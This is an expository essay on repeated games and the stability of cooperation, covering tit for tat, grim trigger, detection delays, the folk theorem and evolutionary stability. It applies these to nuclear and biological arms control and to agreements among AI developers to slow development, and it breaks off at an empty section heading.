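# Whether cooperation lasts in repeated games about AI development, nuclear weapons and biological weapons

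## What does it mean for an agreement between rivals to be stable?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again and can respond to what happened earlier. Economists, biologists and political scientists use repeated games to study cooperation that no authority enforces, and agreements between rival powers are a standard case. No court can compel a nuclear state to honour a treaty, so the treaty lasts only while its members would rather keep it than break it. The same is true of the international ban on biological weapons, and of proposals that competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) slow down together. Loosely, an agreement is stable if its members keep it despite the temptation to break it. Game theorists have more than one exact definition of stability,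 and an agreement can meet one without meeting another.

Much of the theory began as work on disarmament. In the 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned a series of reports from Mathematica, a firm in Princeton. According to Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn brought together the theorists, among them John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, with Richard Stearns, studied gradual disarmament when neither side knows the other's arsenal or weapons technology, and so cannot tell what an agreement would be worth to it. They modelled this as a repeated game in which the players are not sure which game they are playing, so every move may reveal information. The reports date from 1966 to 1968, but the authors published them as a book only in 1995. One of their findings, as Sorin summarises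 it, was that both sides may stand to gain from cooperation and still be unable to sustain it, because of missing information, lack of trust and the possibility of cheating.

It is easier to begin with a case in which both sides know exactly what is at stake.

### A single round

Two states, A and B, have agreed to limit a weapon. Each now decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep to the limit (cooperate) or build beyond it (defect). In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

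| | B keeps the limit | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs have standard labels: T = 5 for defecting alone (the temptation), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and S = 0 for cooperating alone (the sucker's payoff).

If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by building and 3 by keeping it too. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by keeping the limit. A therefore does better by building whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both build and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by keeping the limit. Each state needs to know only its own payoffs to see that building is better. Trusting its rival gives a state more reason to build, because it gains 2 by building if it is certain the rival will keep the limit, but only 1 if it expects the rival to build.

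Game theorists call any game with this structure, T > R > P > S, a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

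The game changes if a weapon is so dangerous to its owner that a state would rather see nobody have it than be the only one that does. Then R is greater than T, and the game is a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. With typical payoffs, a hunter gets 4 if both go for the stag, 0 if he goes for it alone, and 3 for a hare whatever the other does. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both settling for hare, which is worse for each of them. A hunter who thinks his partner will go for the stag with probability p expects 4p from joining him, so he should join only if p is above three quarters. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and as a question of trust.

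Two governments in a stag hunt can solve their problem by convincing each other that they intend to cooperate. That isn't enough in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where each government gains by defecting even if it expects the other to cooperate, so something has to change the payoffs. People disagree about which game AI developers are in, and the answer depends largely on how much each developer fears its own product.

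### What repetition adds

When the same two states meet every year, each can make this year's choice depend on last year's. A strategy in a repeated game is therefore a rule for what a player does after every possible history. Always cooperating and always defecting are strategies that ignore history. Under tit for tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Nash described grim trigger in the early 1950s, in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

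Future payoffs count for less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, measures how much less, as a number between 0 and 1 that combines patience with the chance of another round. If a government values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's and sees a 95% chance that the contest will still be going on, then δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. A payoff of 3 in every round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ), or about 30.

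The threat of future punishment deters only players who are patient enough. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) gives the example of a player who can take 10 a year indefinitely, or grab 100 once and get nothing afterward. Grabbing brings an extra 90 today. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the future payments lost are worth exactly 90 today, so any less patient player will grab. Aumann concludes that parties who insist on peace at once may never get it, because later punishment deters only those who can wait.

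The chance of another round matters just as much. Suppose both states know that the tenth round is the last. Both defect in round ten because they have no future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People in experiments seldom behave this way until the last few rounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and theorists have done much work to explain why. Still, most models of lasting cooperation assume that no player knows which round will be the last.

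The next table shows what players earn when they use three of these rules against one another, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9. Each number is the total for the player using the rule on the left.

| | against tit for tat | against always cooperate | against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

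A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 9.

If the two states choose only between tit for tat and always defecting, the repeated game is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation yields 30 and exploiting a cooperator yields 14, so R is greater than T. This stag hunt is fairly easy because a state does better with tit for tat as long as it believes the chance of its rival also playing tit for tat is greater than one in seventeen.

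### Three tests of the same agreement

Let s be the strategy that the agreement prescribes, and let V(x, s) be the total payoff a player earns by using strategy x against an opponent who uses s.

**Does anyone gain by leaving?** The agreement is a Nash equilibrium if V(s, s) ≥ V(x, s) for every alternative x. In the example, mutual tit for tat meets this condition. Keeping to it earns 30, while constant defection earns 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26, and no other deviation earns more than 30. Always cooperating does not meet the condition, because a defector earns 50 against it. Mutual defection does, because no policy earns more than 10 against a rival who always defects. An arms race can therefore be as stable as a treaty, and this condition alone is no reason to expect one over the other.

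Theorists often require more than a Nash equilibrium, because it may rest on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain best replies after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. Tit for tat fails this test. If A defects once and both sides then follow the rule, B retaliates while A returns to cooperation, then A retaliates while B cooperates, and they keep alternating. B would do better to overlook the defection, which would bring it 30, than to retaliate, which brings it about 26. Grim trigger passes the test because once both sides are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone.

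A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players' choices depend only on the present state of the game, such as the size of each arsenal, and not on how the players got there. In the basic repeated prisoner's dilemma, the state is the same in every round, so players under this restriction cannot punish past defection and always defect. The restriction is more interesting in models where weapons or technology accumulate, because the state can then change from round to round.

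**Would a rare rival strategy spread?** The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price developed this test in the early 1970s. A few newcomers using another strategy x enter a large population in which everybody uses s. Strategies that score above the average become more common, and the others become rarer. The strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every x other than s, either V(s, s) > V(x, s), or V(s, s) = V(x, s) and V(s, x) > V(x, x). The newcomers must do worse against the established players than those players do against one another. If the newcomers do equally well, they must do worse against one another than the established players do against them.

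Under the usual rule, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its score, constant defectors that make up 1% of a tit-for-tat population shrink to about half a per cent in one generation. Aumann's remark that strategic equilibrium and population equilibrium have the same equations is nearly right. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium with itself, but some Nash equilibria fail the condition for ties and so are not evolutionarily stable.

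In political applications, the population consists of governments or firms that drop policies that have done badly and copy those that have done well. This seems a reasonable description of a few dozen AI companies, but it fits two nuclear superpowers poorly.

**Which strategy exploits this one?** The analyst takes a known cooperative strategy, s, and looks for the best way to exploit it. In the simplest version, x is a counter-strategy to s if V(x, s) > V(s, s), meaning that the cheat earns more than a loyal party would have. Such an x exists exactly when s fails Nash's test, so the search gives the same yes-or-no answer as that test, but it also shows how a rival would cheat and how much it would gain. Rivals may also care more about who is ahead than about their own total. In that case, the condition is V(x, s) > V(s, x), meaning that the cheat ends up with more than the victim.

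Tit for tat shows that a strategy can pass one test of stability and fail another. At δ = 0.9 it passes Nash's test but fails the evolutionary one, because players who always cooperate can enter the population. Each player earns 30 in every pairing of the two strategies, so nothing drives the newcomers out, and once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them. A constant defector also finishes ahead of tit for tat, 14 to 9. The defector earns less than half of what cooperation would have brought, which is a bad result for a trading partner but may be acceptable to a state that measures its security by its lead. If the three strategies in the table were the only ones possible, always defecting would be the only one to pass every test. Once any strategy is allowed, it fails the evolutionary test too, because a newcomer who defects first and then copies the other side's last move earns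 10 in every pairing, the same as the constant defectors, and so isn't driven out.

Researchers have overlooked these distinctions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued that tit for tat was evolutionarily stable, while others proved that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak with showing that the two sides had used different definitions. If the last inequality in the evolutionary test is relaxed from > to ≥, so that a newcomer can survive as long as it does not take over, then tit for tat passes in the example above. Any claim that an agreement is "stable" therefore needs to include a definition.

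### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous by winning two computer contests. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, recalls that his interest in game theory grew out of concern about international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war. Computer chess tournaments gave him the idea of inviting experts to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the first contest, in which fourteen programs and one that chose at random met in pairs for 200 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points a match. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 points, and constant mutual defection 200. The top eight programs were the only ones that were never the first to defect. Axelrod then held a larger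 contest with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again, even though the entrants knew the earlier results.

Tit for tat's tournament victories are weaker evidence for the strategy than many readers supposed. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that a player using it can never outscore an opponent. It won none of its matches in the first tournament and would have come last if entries had been ranked by matches won. They also used the published scores to replay the tournament in two stages, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners, for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30%. Tit for tat also finished fourteenth out of fifty in a contest similar to Axelrod's, held for the twentieth anniversary of his book.

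One finding carried over to the replayed tournaments, where the eight programs that never defected first took 99.7% of the victories. This is decent evidence that being willing to cooperate helps when opponents can respond to a defection, but it only weakly supports any particular way of responding.

### What the moves are in practice

Applying the model requires definitions of "cooperate" and "defect", which the table below gives for each of the three cases. The table simplifies all three, since real parties can comply to varying degrees.

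| | AI development | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | Hold development to the speed at which safety work advances (pacing) | Keep warheads and launchers within agreed numbers | Develop, produce and stockpile none, as the 1972 convention requires |
| **Defect** | Develop at full speed (racing), openly or in secret | Build or deploy beyond the limits | Run a secret weapons programme |
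| **Visibility** | Large data centres are hard to hide; what their chips compute is easy to hide | Satellites can count silos, bombers and submarines in port; stored warheads are harder to count | Low: small sites, and equipment that also serves vaccine work |
| **Speed of a breach** | Perhaps months | Usually years | Weeks or months once the expertise exists |
| **Reversibility** | Low: developers can copy a trained model, and its lead may feed the next one | Moderate: crews can dismantle missiles, but the know-how remains | Stocks are easy to destroy; nobody can recall a contagious agent after release |

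Each of the last three rows concerns a different part of the model. Visibility determines which strategies are available, because a government cannot copy its rival's last move if it did not see it. In the disarmament problem that Aumann and Maschler studied, each side had to infer the other's strength from its behaviour. The biological case is closer to that problem than to the simple table of payoffs.

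In an arms agreement, a round lasts as long as it takes to notice a breach and respond to it. A government with a discount factor δ of 0.9 per year that needs five years to discover cheating effectively has a δ of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Stability depends on how this delay compares with the response window, the time a compliant party has to answer a breakout (a secret or sudden departure from the agreement) before the lead becomes decisive. A slow nuclear build-up usually leaves a fairly wide window, while an AI developer that pulls ahead in a few months may leave a narrow one.

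Reversibility is the hardest of the three to fit into a repeated game, where the players face the same payoffs every round, however badly the last one went. If a breakout in AI gave one side a lasting advantage, or a nuclear first strike destroyed the other side's forces, the victim would face a different and worse game, or none. A defector is held to 14 points against tit for tat only if the victim can still retaliate in the second round.

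## When does the threat of retaliation hold an agreement together?

A state that breaks an agreement gains at once and suffers later. The threat of retaliation deters it only if the later loss, after discounting, is at least as large as the immediate gain. How patient the parties need to be depends on the payoffs, how fast they notice a breach and how they respond.

### How patient the parties must be

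Suppose both states follow grim trigger, so that one defection ends cooperation for good. A state that keeps to the agreement earns R in every round, for a total of R/(1 − δ). A state that defects earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for the discount factor δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Few governments value next year less than half as much as this year, so most meet this condition if a breach comes to light within a year. A player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, so no punishment is harsher than grim trigger. If δ is below 1/2, therefore, no strategy can sustain full cooperation.

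Tit for tat is more forgiving and therefore needs more patience. A rival can defect, cooperate for one round while the other side retaliates, and then defect again. This cycle pays T, S, T, S and so on, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), and deterring it requires

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 in the example. At δ = 0.6, alternating against tit for tat earns 7.8, cooperating earns 7.5 and constant defection earns 6.5. A cheat who accepts the retaliation and comes back for more does better than one who leaves for good. In general, tit for tat has to meet both conditions, and Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, warns that it is stable only if δ is high enough.

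The parties can also agree on a punishment of fixed length. If both defect for k rounds after a breach and then return to cooperating, deterrence requires δ + δ² + ... + δᵏ to be at least (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1 here. One round of punishment is too short for any δ below 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.54, so punishing forever deters little more than punishing for three rounds.

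A patient state may still be unwilling to carry out the threats that tit for tat requires. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that mutual tit for tat is subgame-perfect only if δ fits the payoffs exactly. Retaliating and forgiving must be equally good for a player whose rival is about to return to cooperation, which requires a δ of 2/3 in the running example. Defecting again and cooperating while the rival retaliates must be equally good for a player who has just defected, which requires a δ of 1/4, so no δ meets both requirements. Kalai and colleagues found that every equilibrium in which at least one player responds only to the other's past moves depends on an exact δ in the same way, except constant mutual defection. A robust rule for retaliation therefore has to take account of who broke the agreement first,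 so that a party doesn't treat justified retaliation as a new offence.

### Slow detection and unequal terms

A cheat who goes unnoticed for L rounds earns T in each of them before the punishment begins. Under grim trigger, the condition becomes

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, δ must be at least 0.71 if detection takes two rounds and 0.87 if it takes five. A government with a δ of 0.9 would keep an agreement if cheating took six years to detect, but not if it took seven.

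A delayed response weakens tit for tat more than grim trigger. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each side copies what the other did five years earlier. A state that repeatedly builds for five years and then complies for five earns about 31.4, compared with 30 for constant compliance. Under grim trigger with the same delay, a state that cheats would earn about 26.4.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) derives the equivalent condition in continuous time, where only the product of the discount rate and the detection lag (the time needed to catch a cheat) matters. Halving the detection lag therefore helps an agreement as much as halving the discount rate. Governments have more control over the lag, although monitoring has its own costs.

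Fearon also finds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the party with the worse terms loses less if cooperation ends. Suppose a treaty gives one state 4 per round and the other 2, instead of 3 each, while the other payoffs stay the same. The threshold for the disadvantaged state is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. The table gives the lowest δ at which grim trigger sustains each treaty.

| Rounds before detection | Equal terms (3 and 3) | Unequal terms (4 and 2) |
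|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

At δ = 0.9, the unequal treaty holds with a detection delay of up to only two rounds, compared with six rounds for the equal treaty. A negotiator who wins very favourable terms may therefore give the other side good reason to break the treaty.

### What the folk theorem promises

Game theorists knew in the 1950s that repetition could sustain cooperation, as well as many other outcomes. They called the general result the folk theorem because nobody had published it at first. The economist James Friedman proved an important version in 1971. Suppose the stage game can produce a set of average payoffs that gives every player more than one of its Nash equilibria would. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those payoffs. The players follow an agreed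 plan, and if anyone departs from it, they all switch permanently to that Nash equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin later showed that in most games it is enough for each player to get more than the minimum that the others can hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, both conditions require each player's average payoff to be above P.

The theorem also covers many unfair arrangements. In one, A openly builds every second year and B never builds, so A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. If both sides know that any departure from this pattern will bring permanent mutual defection, neither gains by departing as long as δ is at least about 0.85. B accepts the arrangement because mutual defection would give it only 1 per round.

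Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The folk theorems establish that cooperation is possible but give no reason to expect it over an arms race. Balsgaard (2016) therefore overstates them in *Arms Races and War* by writing that they "ensure that players do not defect". A δ above the threshold means only that an agreement could last if both sides expect it to, although a δ below it is good evidence that the agreement will fail.

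### End dates and pardons

A known final round destroys cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, where cooperating in the last round is itself an equilibrium. Fearon considers this a minor problem even in the prisoner's dilemma, because it disappears if the date of the last round is not common knowledge. The expiry of a treaty also doesn't end the rivalry, so a state can still punish its rival afterward.

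An uncertain end matters because it lowers δ. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's, apart from any chance that the contest will end. If it would notice cheating within a year, its δ is at least 1/2 as long as the chance of the contest ending each year is no more than about 47%. If detection takes five years, that chance must be no more than about 8%. AI developers who expect a breakthrough to settle their race within a few years would therefore need to detect cheating quickly for any such agreement to hold, even if no defection could itself end the game.

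Another problem is that punishment usually hurts both sides. Under grim trigger, a breach leaves each state with 1 per round, when each could get 3 by resuming cooperation. Both would gain from renegotiating, and a state considering cheating can foresee this. At δ = 0.9, a state that cheats and is immediately pardoned gets 5 and then 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 32, compared with 30 for complying. If it expects that pardon, the threat of permanent punishment won't deter it. Grim trigger is still subgame-perfect, because that test doesn't consider changes that both states make together.

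One answer is a punishment that benefits the victim, who then has no reason to cut it short. After a breach, the cheat must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. The victim earns 5 in the punishment round instead of 3. The cheat earns 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, for a total of 29.3, which is slightly less than it would have earned by complying. If the cheat defects in the punishment round, it gets 1 for that round but must still go through the punishment before cooperation resumes. This arrangement works if δ is at least 2/3.

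An arms treaty could punish a state caught cheating by requiring it to keep to the limits while its rival builds for a time. Governments may find that hard to accept, especially if the extra weapons would outlast the punishment. A state can also threaten to quit an agreement to bargain for better terms. Fearon gives the example of trade disputes in which one government, typically the United States, threatened tariffs unless its partners offered better access to their markets.

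### Retaliation by mistake

In all these calculations, each side eventually learns for certain what the other did. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists several reasons why this may not happen in an arms race. A state may misrepresent its plans, its rival may have poor intelligence, and officials may misinterpret what they see. Forces that leaders do not fully control may also breach the agreement without orders.

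In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, George Downs and David Rocke simulated tacit bargaining, in which states try to influence each other through their actions instead of formal talks, to examine how misreading a rival affects it. Some simulated states copied the rival's last increase or cut in arms, more cautious ones answered a cut with a smaller cut, and others kept building whatever happened. Each side had a biased perception of the other. Downs and Rocke explained the size of the bias by saying that a smaller one would be historically naive and that a larger one "makes tacit bargaining almost impossible".

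In a 1990 book, Downs and Rocke applied trigger strategies to this problem, using an approach that the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter had developed for price-fixing cartels. Each state has only a rough estimate of the other's arms level. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the state retaliates for a time and then returns to restraint. Because estimates are sometimes too high, a state occasionally retaliates when nobody has cheated.

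A simplified example with the running payoffs shows how much false alarms can reduce an agreement's value. Suppose δ is 0.9 and both sides see the same alarm, which goes off in half of the rounds with a breach and in 5% of the rounds in which both comply. Deterring a breach then requires at least four rounds of mutual defection after every alarm. The states spend about a sixth of their time in mutual defection because of false alarms, and the agreement is worth about 27 to each of them, compared with 30 if there were no false alarms. Grim trigger would reduce its value to about 24, since the first false alarm would end cooperation for good. If false alarms occur in 20% of the rounds in which both comply, no length of punishment deters a breach.

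Both states in this example can work out that the alarm is false, because neither has a reason to cheat. They must still retaliate, because if they ignored alarms they believed to be false, cheating would carry no penalty and both would start to cheat. It therefore makes sense to forgive apparent breaches only up to a point, which depends on how well the alarm distinguishes cheating from compliance.

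Errors do more harm if only one side knows about them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model two rivals who take turns to move first and who each suspect the other may be a type that is always hostile. A peaceful first move sometimes looks hostile to the other side. To isolate the effect of learning, they assume the players care only about the present round, so threats of future punishment don't affect their choices.

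If both rivals see the error, a peaceful player understands why the other has turned hostile and keeps making peaceful moves until one gets through. Two peaceful players are therefore certain to settle into peace eventually. If only the side that made the error sees it, the other side faces hostility it cannot explain, concludes that its rival is probably hostile, and responds in kind. When errors are rare enough, a single one in the first round can start a conflict that never ends, because a player who thinks errors almost never happen takes an apparently hostile move as strong evidence of bad intentions.

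Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider rivals who remember only the last move. These rivals fall into conflict but occasionally start cooperating again, because once enough time has passed, they can infer little from a conflict about who wanted it. The share of time they spend in conflict doesn't fall to zero even as errors become extremely rare, because each error then damages trust more.

This makes a case for bodies that investigate suspected breaches and publish their findings, even if they cannot punish anyone. The World Trade Organization is an international example. *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park, 2009) analyses its role as an impartial third party. Countries receive only imperfect and private signs that a partner has broken the rules, and the organisation gives an opinion that they can all see.

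### How mistrust can start a race

Two states may also see each other's actions clearly but be unsure of each other's motives. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two governments that decide once, at the same time, whether to build a new weapon. Each government has its own cost of building, c, which includes political and moral reluctance as well as money, and doesn't know the other's. If only one builds, it gains an advantage worth μ and the other loses d. If neither builds, both get 0.

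A government whose cost of building is less than μ will build regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Every other government is in a stag hunt and will build only if it thinks its rival is likely to. Baliga and Sjöström show that even a tiny share of governments with costs below μ can be enough to make every government build.

Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, with μ = 0.5 and d = 12, so that 5% of governments are committed builders. A government with a cost of 1 would not build if it were sure its rival would not. But a 5% chance that the rival will build makes building worthwhile for any government with a cost below 1.075, which raises the share of builders to about 11%. That makes building worthwhile up to a cost of 1.74, and the share rises to 17%. After nine such steps everyone builds, including governments that would much prefer not to. Each government can work through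 these steps in advance, so they all build at the same time.

This happens in general if F(c) × d ≥ c at every cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or less. A race is then the only equilibrium, no matter how small μ is. Evenly spread costs meet the condition, but many other distributions do not. If 5% of governments were committed builders and all the rest had a cost of about 8, the reasoning would stop immediately, because a 5% risk is far too small to make the others build. The result therefore depends on governments existing at every level of reluctance between the two extremes, or at least on their rivals believing that they do.

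Talk can break the chain, even though every government has a reason to sound peaceful, since it wants its rival not to build. Baliga and Sjöström add a stage in which each side sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message before deciding. In their solution, the most reluctant governments send the conciliatory message, and so do the committed builders, who hope to catch others off guard. Those in between, who care most about knowing what the rival will do, send the aggressive message. If both sides send the aggressive message, neither builds. If both send the conciliatory one, only the committed builders build. If the messages differ, both sides build.

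When committed builders are rare enough, talks before governments decide whether to build reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero. But the talks leave honest governments exposed to others that only pretend to want restraint. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's but had no intention of keeping to the limit.

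Repeating the game can also discourage states from building. In Balsgaard's model, two states play almost the same game in every period, on the understanding that if either builds, both will build from then on, except for pacifists, who never build. A state now has a reason for restraint that it lacks in a single round, because building may set off a race that neither side wants.

Repetition can greatly reduce the share of states that build. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the advantage of building alone is 0.2, and the loss from being left behind is 0.8. Half of all states then build in a single round. In the repeated game with δ = 0.9, only about 6% build, although 20% would build in a single round even if they were certain of the other side's restraint. Balsgaard offers this as an explanation of why so few states have acquired nuclear weapons, but it is one of several. The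 pessimistic outcome is still possible, because building in every round whatever happens remains an equilibrium when Baliga and Sjöström's original game is repeated.

Balsgaard concludes that having more pacifists reduces both fear and building in a single round but increases building in the repeated game, because an aggressive state is more likely to get away with building. If the share of pacifists in the example rises from 20% to 30%, the share of states that build falls from 50% to 40% in a single round but rises from about 6% to 8% in the repeated game. Balsgaard takes this as a warning against promising never to acquire nuclear weapons whatever others do. The warning is plausible, but the calculation doesn't test it cleanly. In this model, the share of pacifists can grow only if the loss from being left behind shrinks, so both change at once.

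### Why a long future can delay agreement

The folk theorem implies that many agreements can hold, but rivals seldom prefer the same one. Before they can enforce a treaty, they have to settle its terms. Fearon argues that researchers had neglected this step by treating the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of the whole problem. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. The bargaining is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its preferred deal until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime.

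Suppose A wants a treaty that gives it 4 points per round and B 2, while B wants the reverse. Until they agree, each gets 1. If breaches are detected after one round and δ is below 3/4, neither treaty is enforceable, so the two states have nothing worth bargaining over. If δ is above 3/4, both treaties are enforceable, and each state has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers. A state that holds out for one more round gives up one point, but if the other state then gives in, it gains two extra points in every later round. The more patient a state is, the more it values those later rounds.

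In the equilibria with delay, each side is always indifferent between giving in and waiting a little longer. With these payoffs, the expected time to agreement is 1/r, where r is the continuous discount rate. That is about nine and a half years at δ = 0.9 and nineteen and a half at δ = 0.95. On average, the loss from waiting cancels everything a state could gain by holding out.

The delay is shorter when the difference between the deals is small compared with what governments lose by having no deal. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and governments discount the future by 10% a year. They agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the least efficient equilibrium. Other equilibria have less delay or none.

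The most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. Real negotiators can usually compromise, and in the example above an equal treaty would give each side 3. In standard models where the parties can propose any division and know each other's preferences, they agree at once, however patient they are. Fearon acknowledges this and replies that governments rarely know how badly the other side needs a deal. A state can then show that it can manage without one only by holding out, and if waiting does it little harm, it has to hold out longer to be convincing. Some models in which the parties have private information and can propose any division produce long delays for this reason, while others predict almost immediate agreement. A long future can therefore delay agreement, but these models don't establish that it generally does.

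States that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so the agreements that researchers can observe are mostly ones that the parties expected to be able to enforce. Fearon summarises a related point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) as the claim that states cooperate only as deeply as they think they can enforce. High compliance may therefore mean that existing treaties require little, and it is weak evidence that states would comply with a more demanding treaty, such as a strict limit on AI development.

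Fearon finds that parties tend to agree sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time, because they have less to win by holding out. Negotiators stuck on the terms of a permanent treaty might therefore find it easier to agree on a short one. But each side would then have less future cooperation to lose by cheating, unless it expects the treaty to be renewed.

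## Can any cooperative strategy withstand every counter-strategy?

Many strategies can sustain cooperation among patient players, but mutual defection can also persist. The evolutionary test narrows these possibilities based on what happens when a few players in a large population switch to a different strategy.

### How tit for tat spreads

Suppose players meet in random pairs and play ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. As before, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, two constant defectors earn 10 each, and in a mixed pair the defector earns 14 and the other player 9. If a share x of the population plays tit for tat and everyone else always defects, the average scores are:

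- Tit for tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x
- Always defect: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

Tit for tat scores higher if 17x is greater than 1, so it spreads once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. When each strategy's share grows in proportion to its score, tit for tat dies out if it starts at 5% of the population. If it starts at 10%, it grows slowly at first, passes half of the population in the thirteenth generation and reaches 90% in the sixteenth.

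A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors therefore fails, but a small group can succeed if its members seek one another out. If they meet each other in a share p of their encounters, they average 9 + 21p, while the defectors average about 10. The group therefore does better than the defectors when more than about one in 21 of its members' encounters are with each other, however small the group is.

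The calculation assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If everyone knew the tenth round was the last, a player who copied the other side for nine rounds and then defected would earn 32 against tit for tat, and this strategy would spread. A 90% chance of another round avoids this problem and gives the same average scores.

Even with a known last round, evolution doesn't always lead to defection. In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) simulated players who cooperate conditionally up to some round and then defect. When new strategies appeared rarely enough, the population settled on defecting from the start. They then added players who cooperate in the first two rounds whatever their opponent does, and others who defect first but respond to this invitation to cooperate. For many payoffs the population cycled between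 mixtures of strategies, although defection from the start was still the only equilibrium outcome.

### How harmless newcomers let in defectors

Once everyone plays tit for tat, constant defectors cannot invade, but unconditional cooperators can enter because they earn the same payoff of 30 as everyone else. Their share of the population then rises and falls by chance.

A defector who enters this mixture earns 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 50 from each unconditional cooperator, while everyone else earns about 30. The defector therefore earns more than the others once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population.

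The outcome then depends on how many players still retaliate. If 1% of the population are defectors, 20% play tit for tat and the rest always cooperate, the defectors grow to about 81% of the population. They then have no unconditional cooperators left to exploit, and tit for tat recovers. If only 10% play tit for tat at the start, their share falls below one in seventeen by the time the unconditional cooperators have gone, and everybody ends up defecting.

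If maintaining the ability to retaliate lowers a player's score at all, selection favors unconditional cooperators over tit-for-tat players, and their spread no longer depends on random drift. For example, if a tit-for-tat player loses 0.1 points per round by monitoring the other side, it earns 29 points over ten rounds of mutual cooperation, while an unconditional cooperator earns 30. Similarly, a government that has caught nobody cheating for twenty years may see cutting its inspectors as an easy way to save money.

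### Why no pure strategy is safe for good

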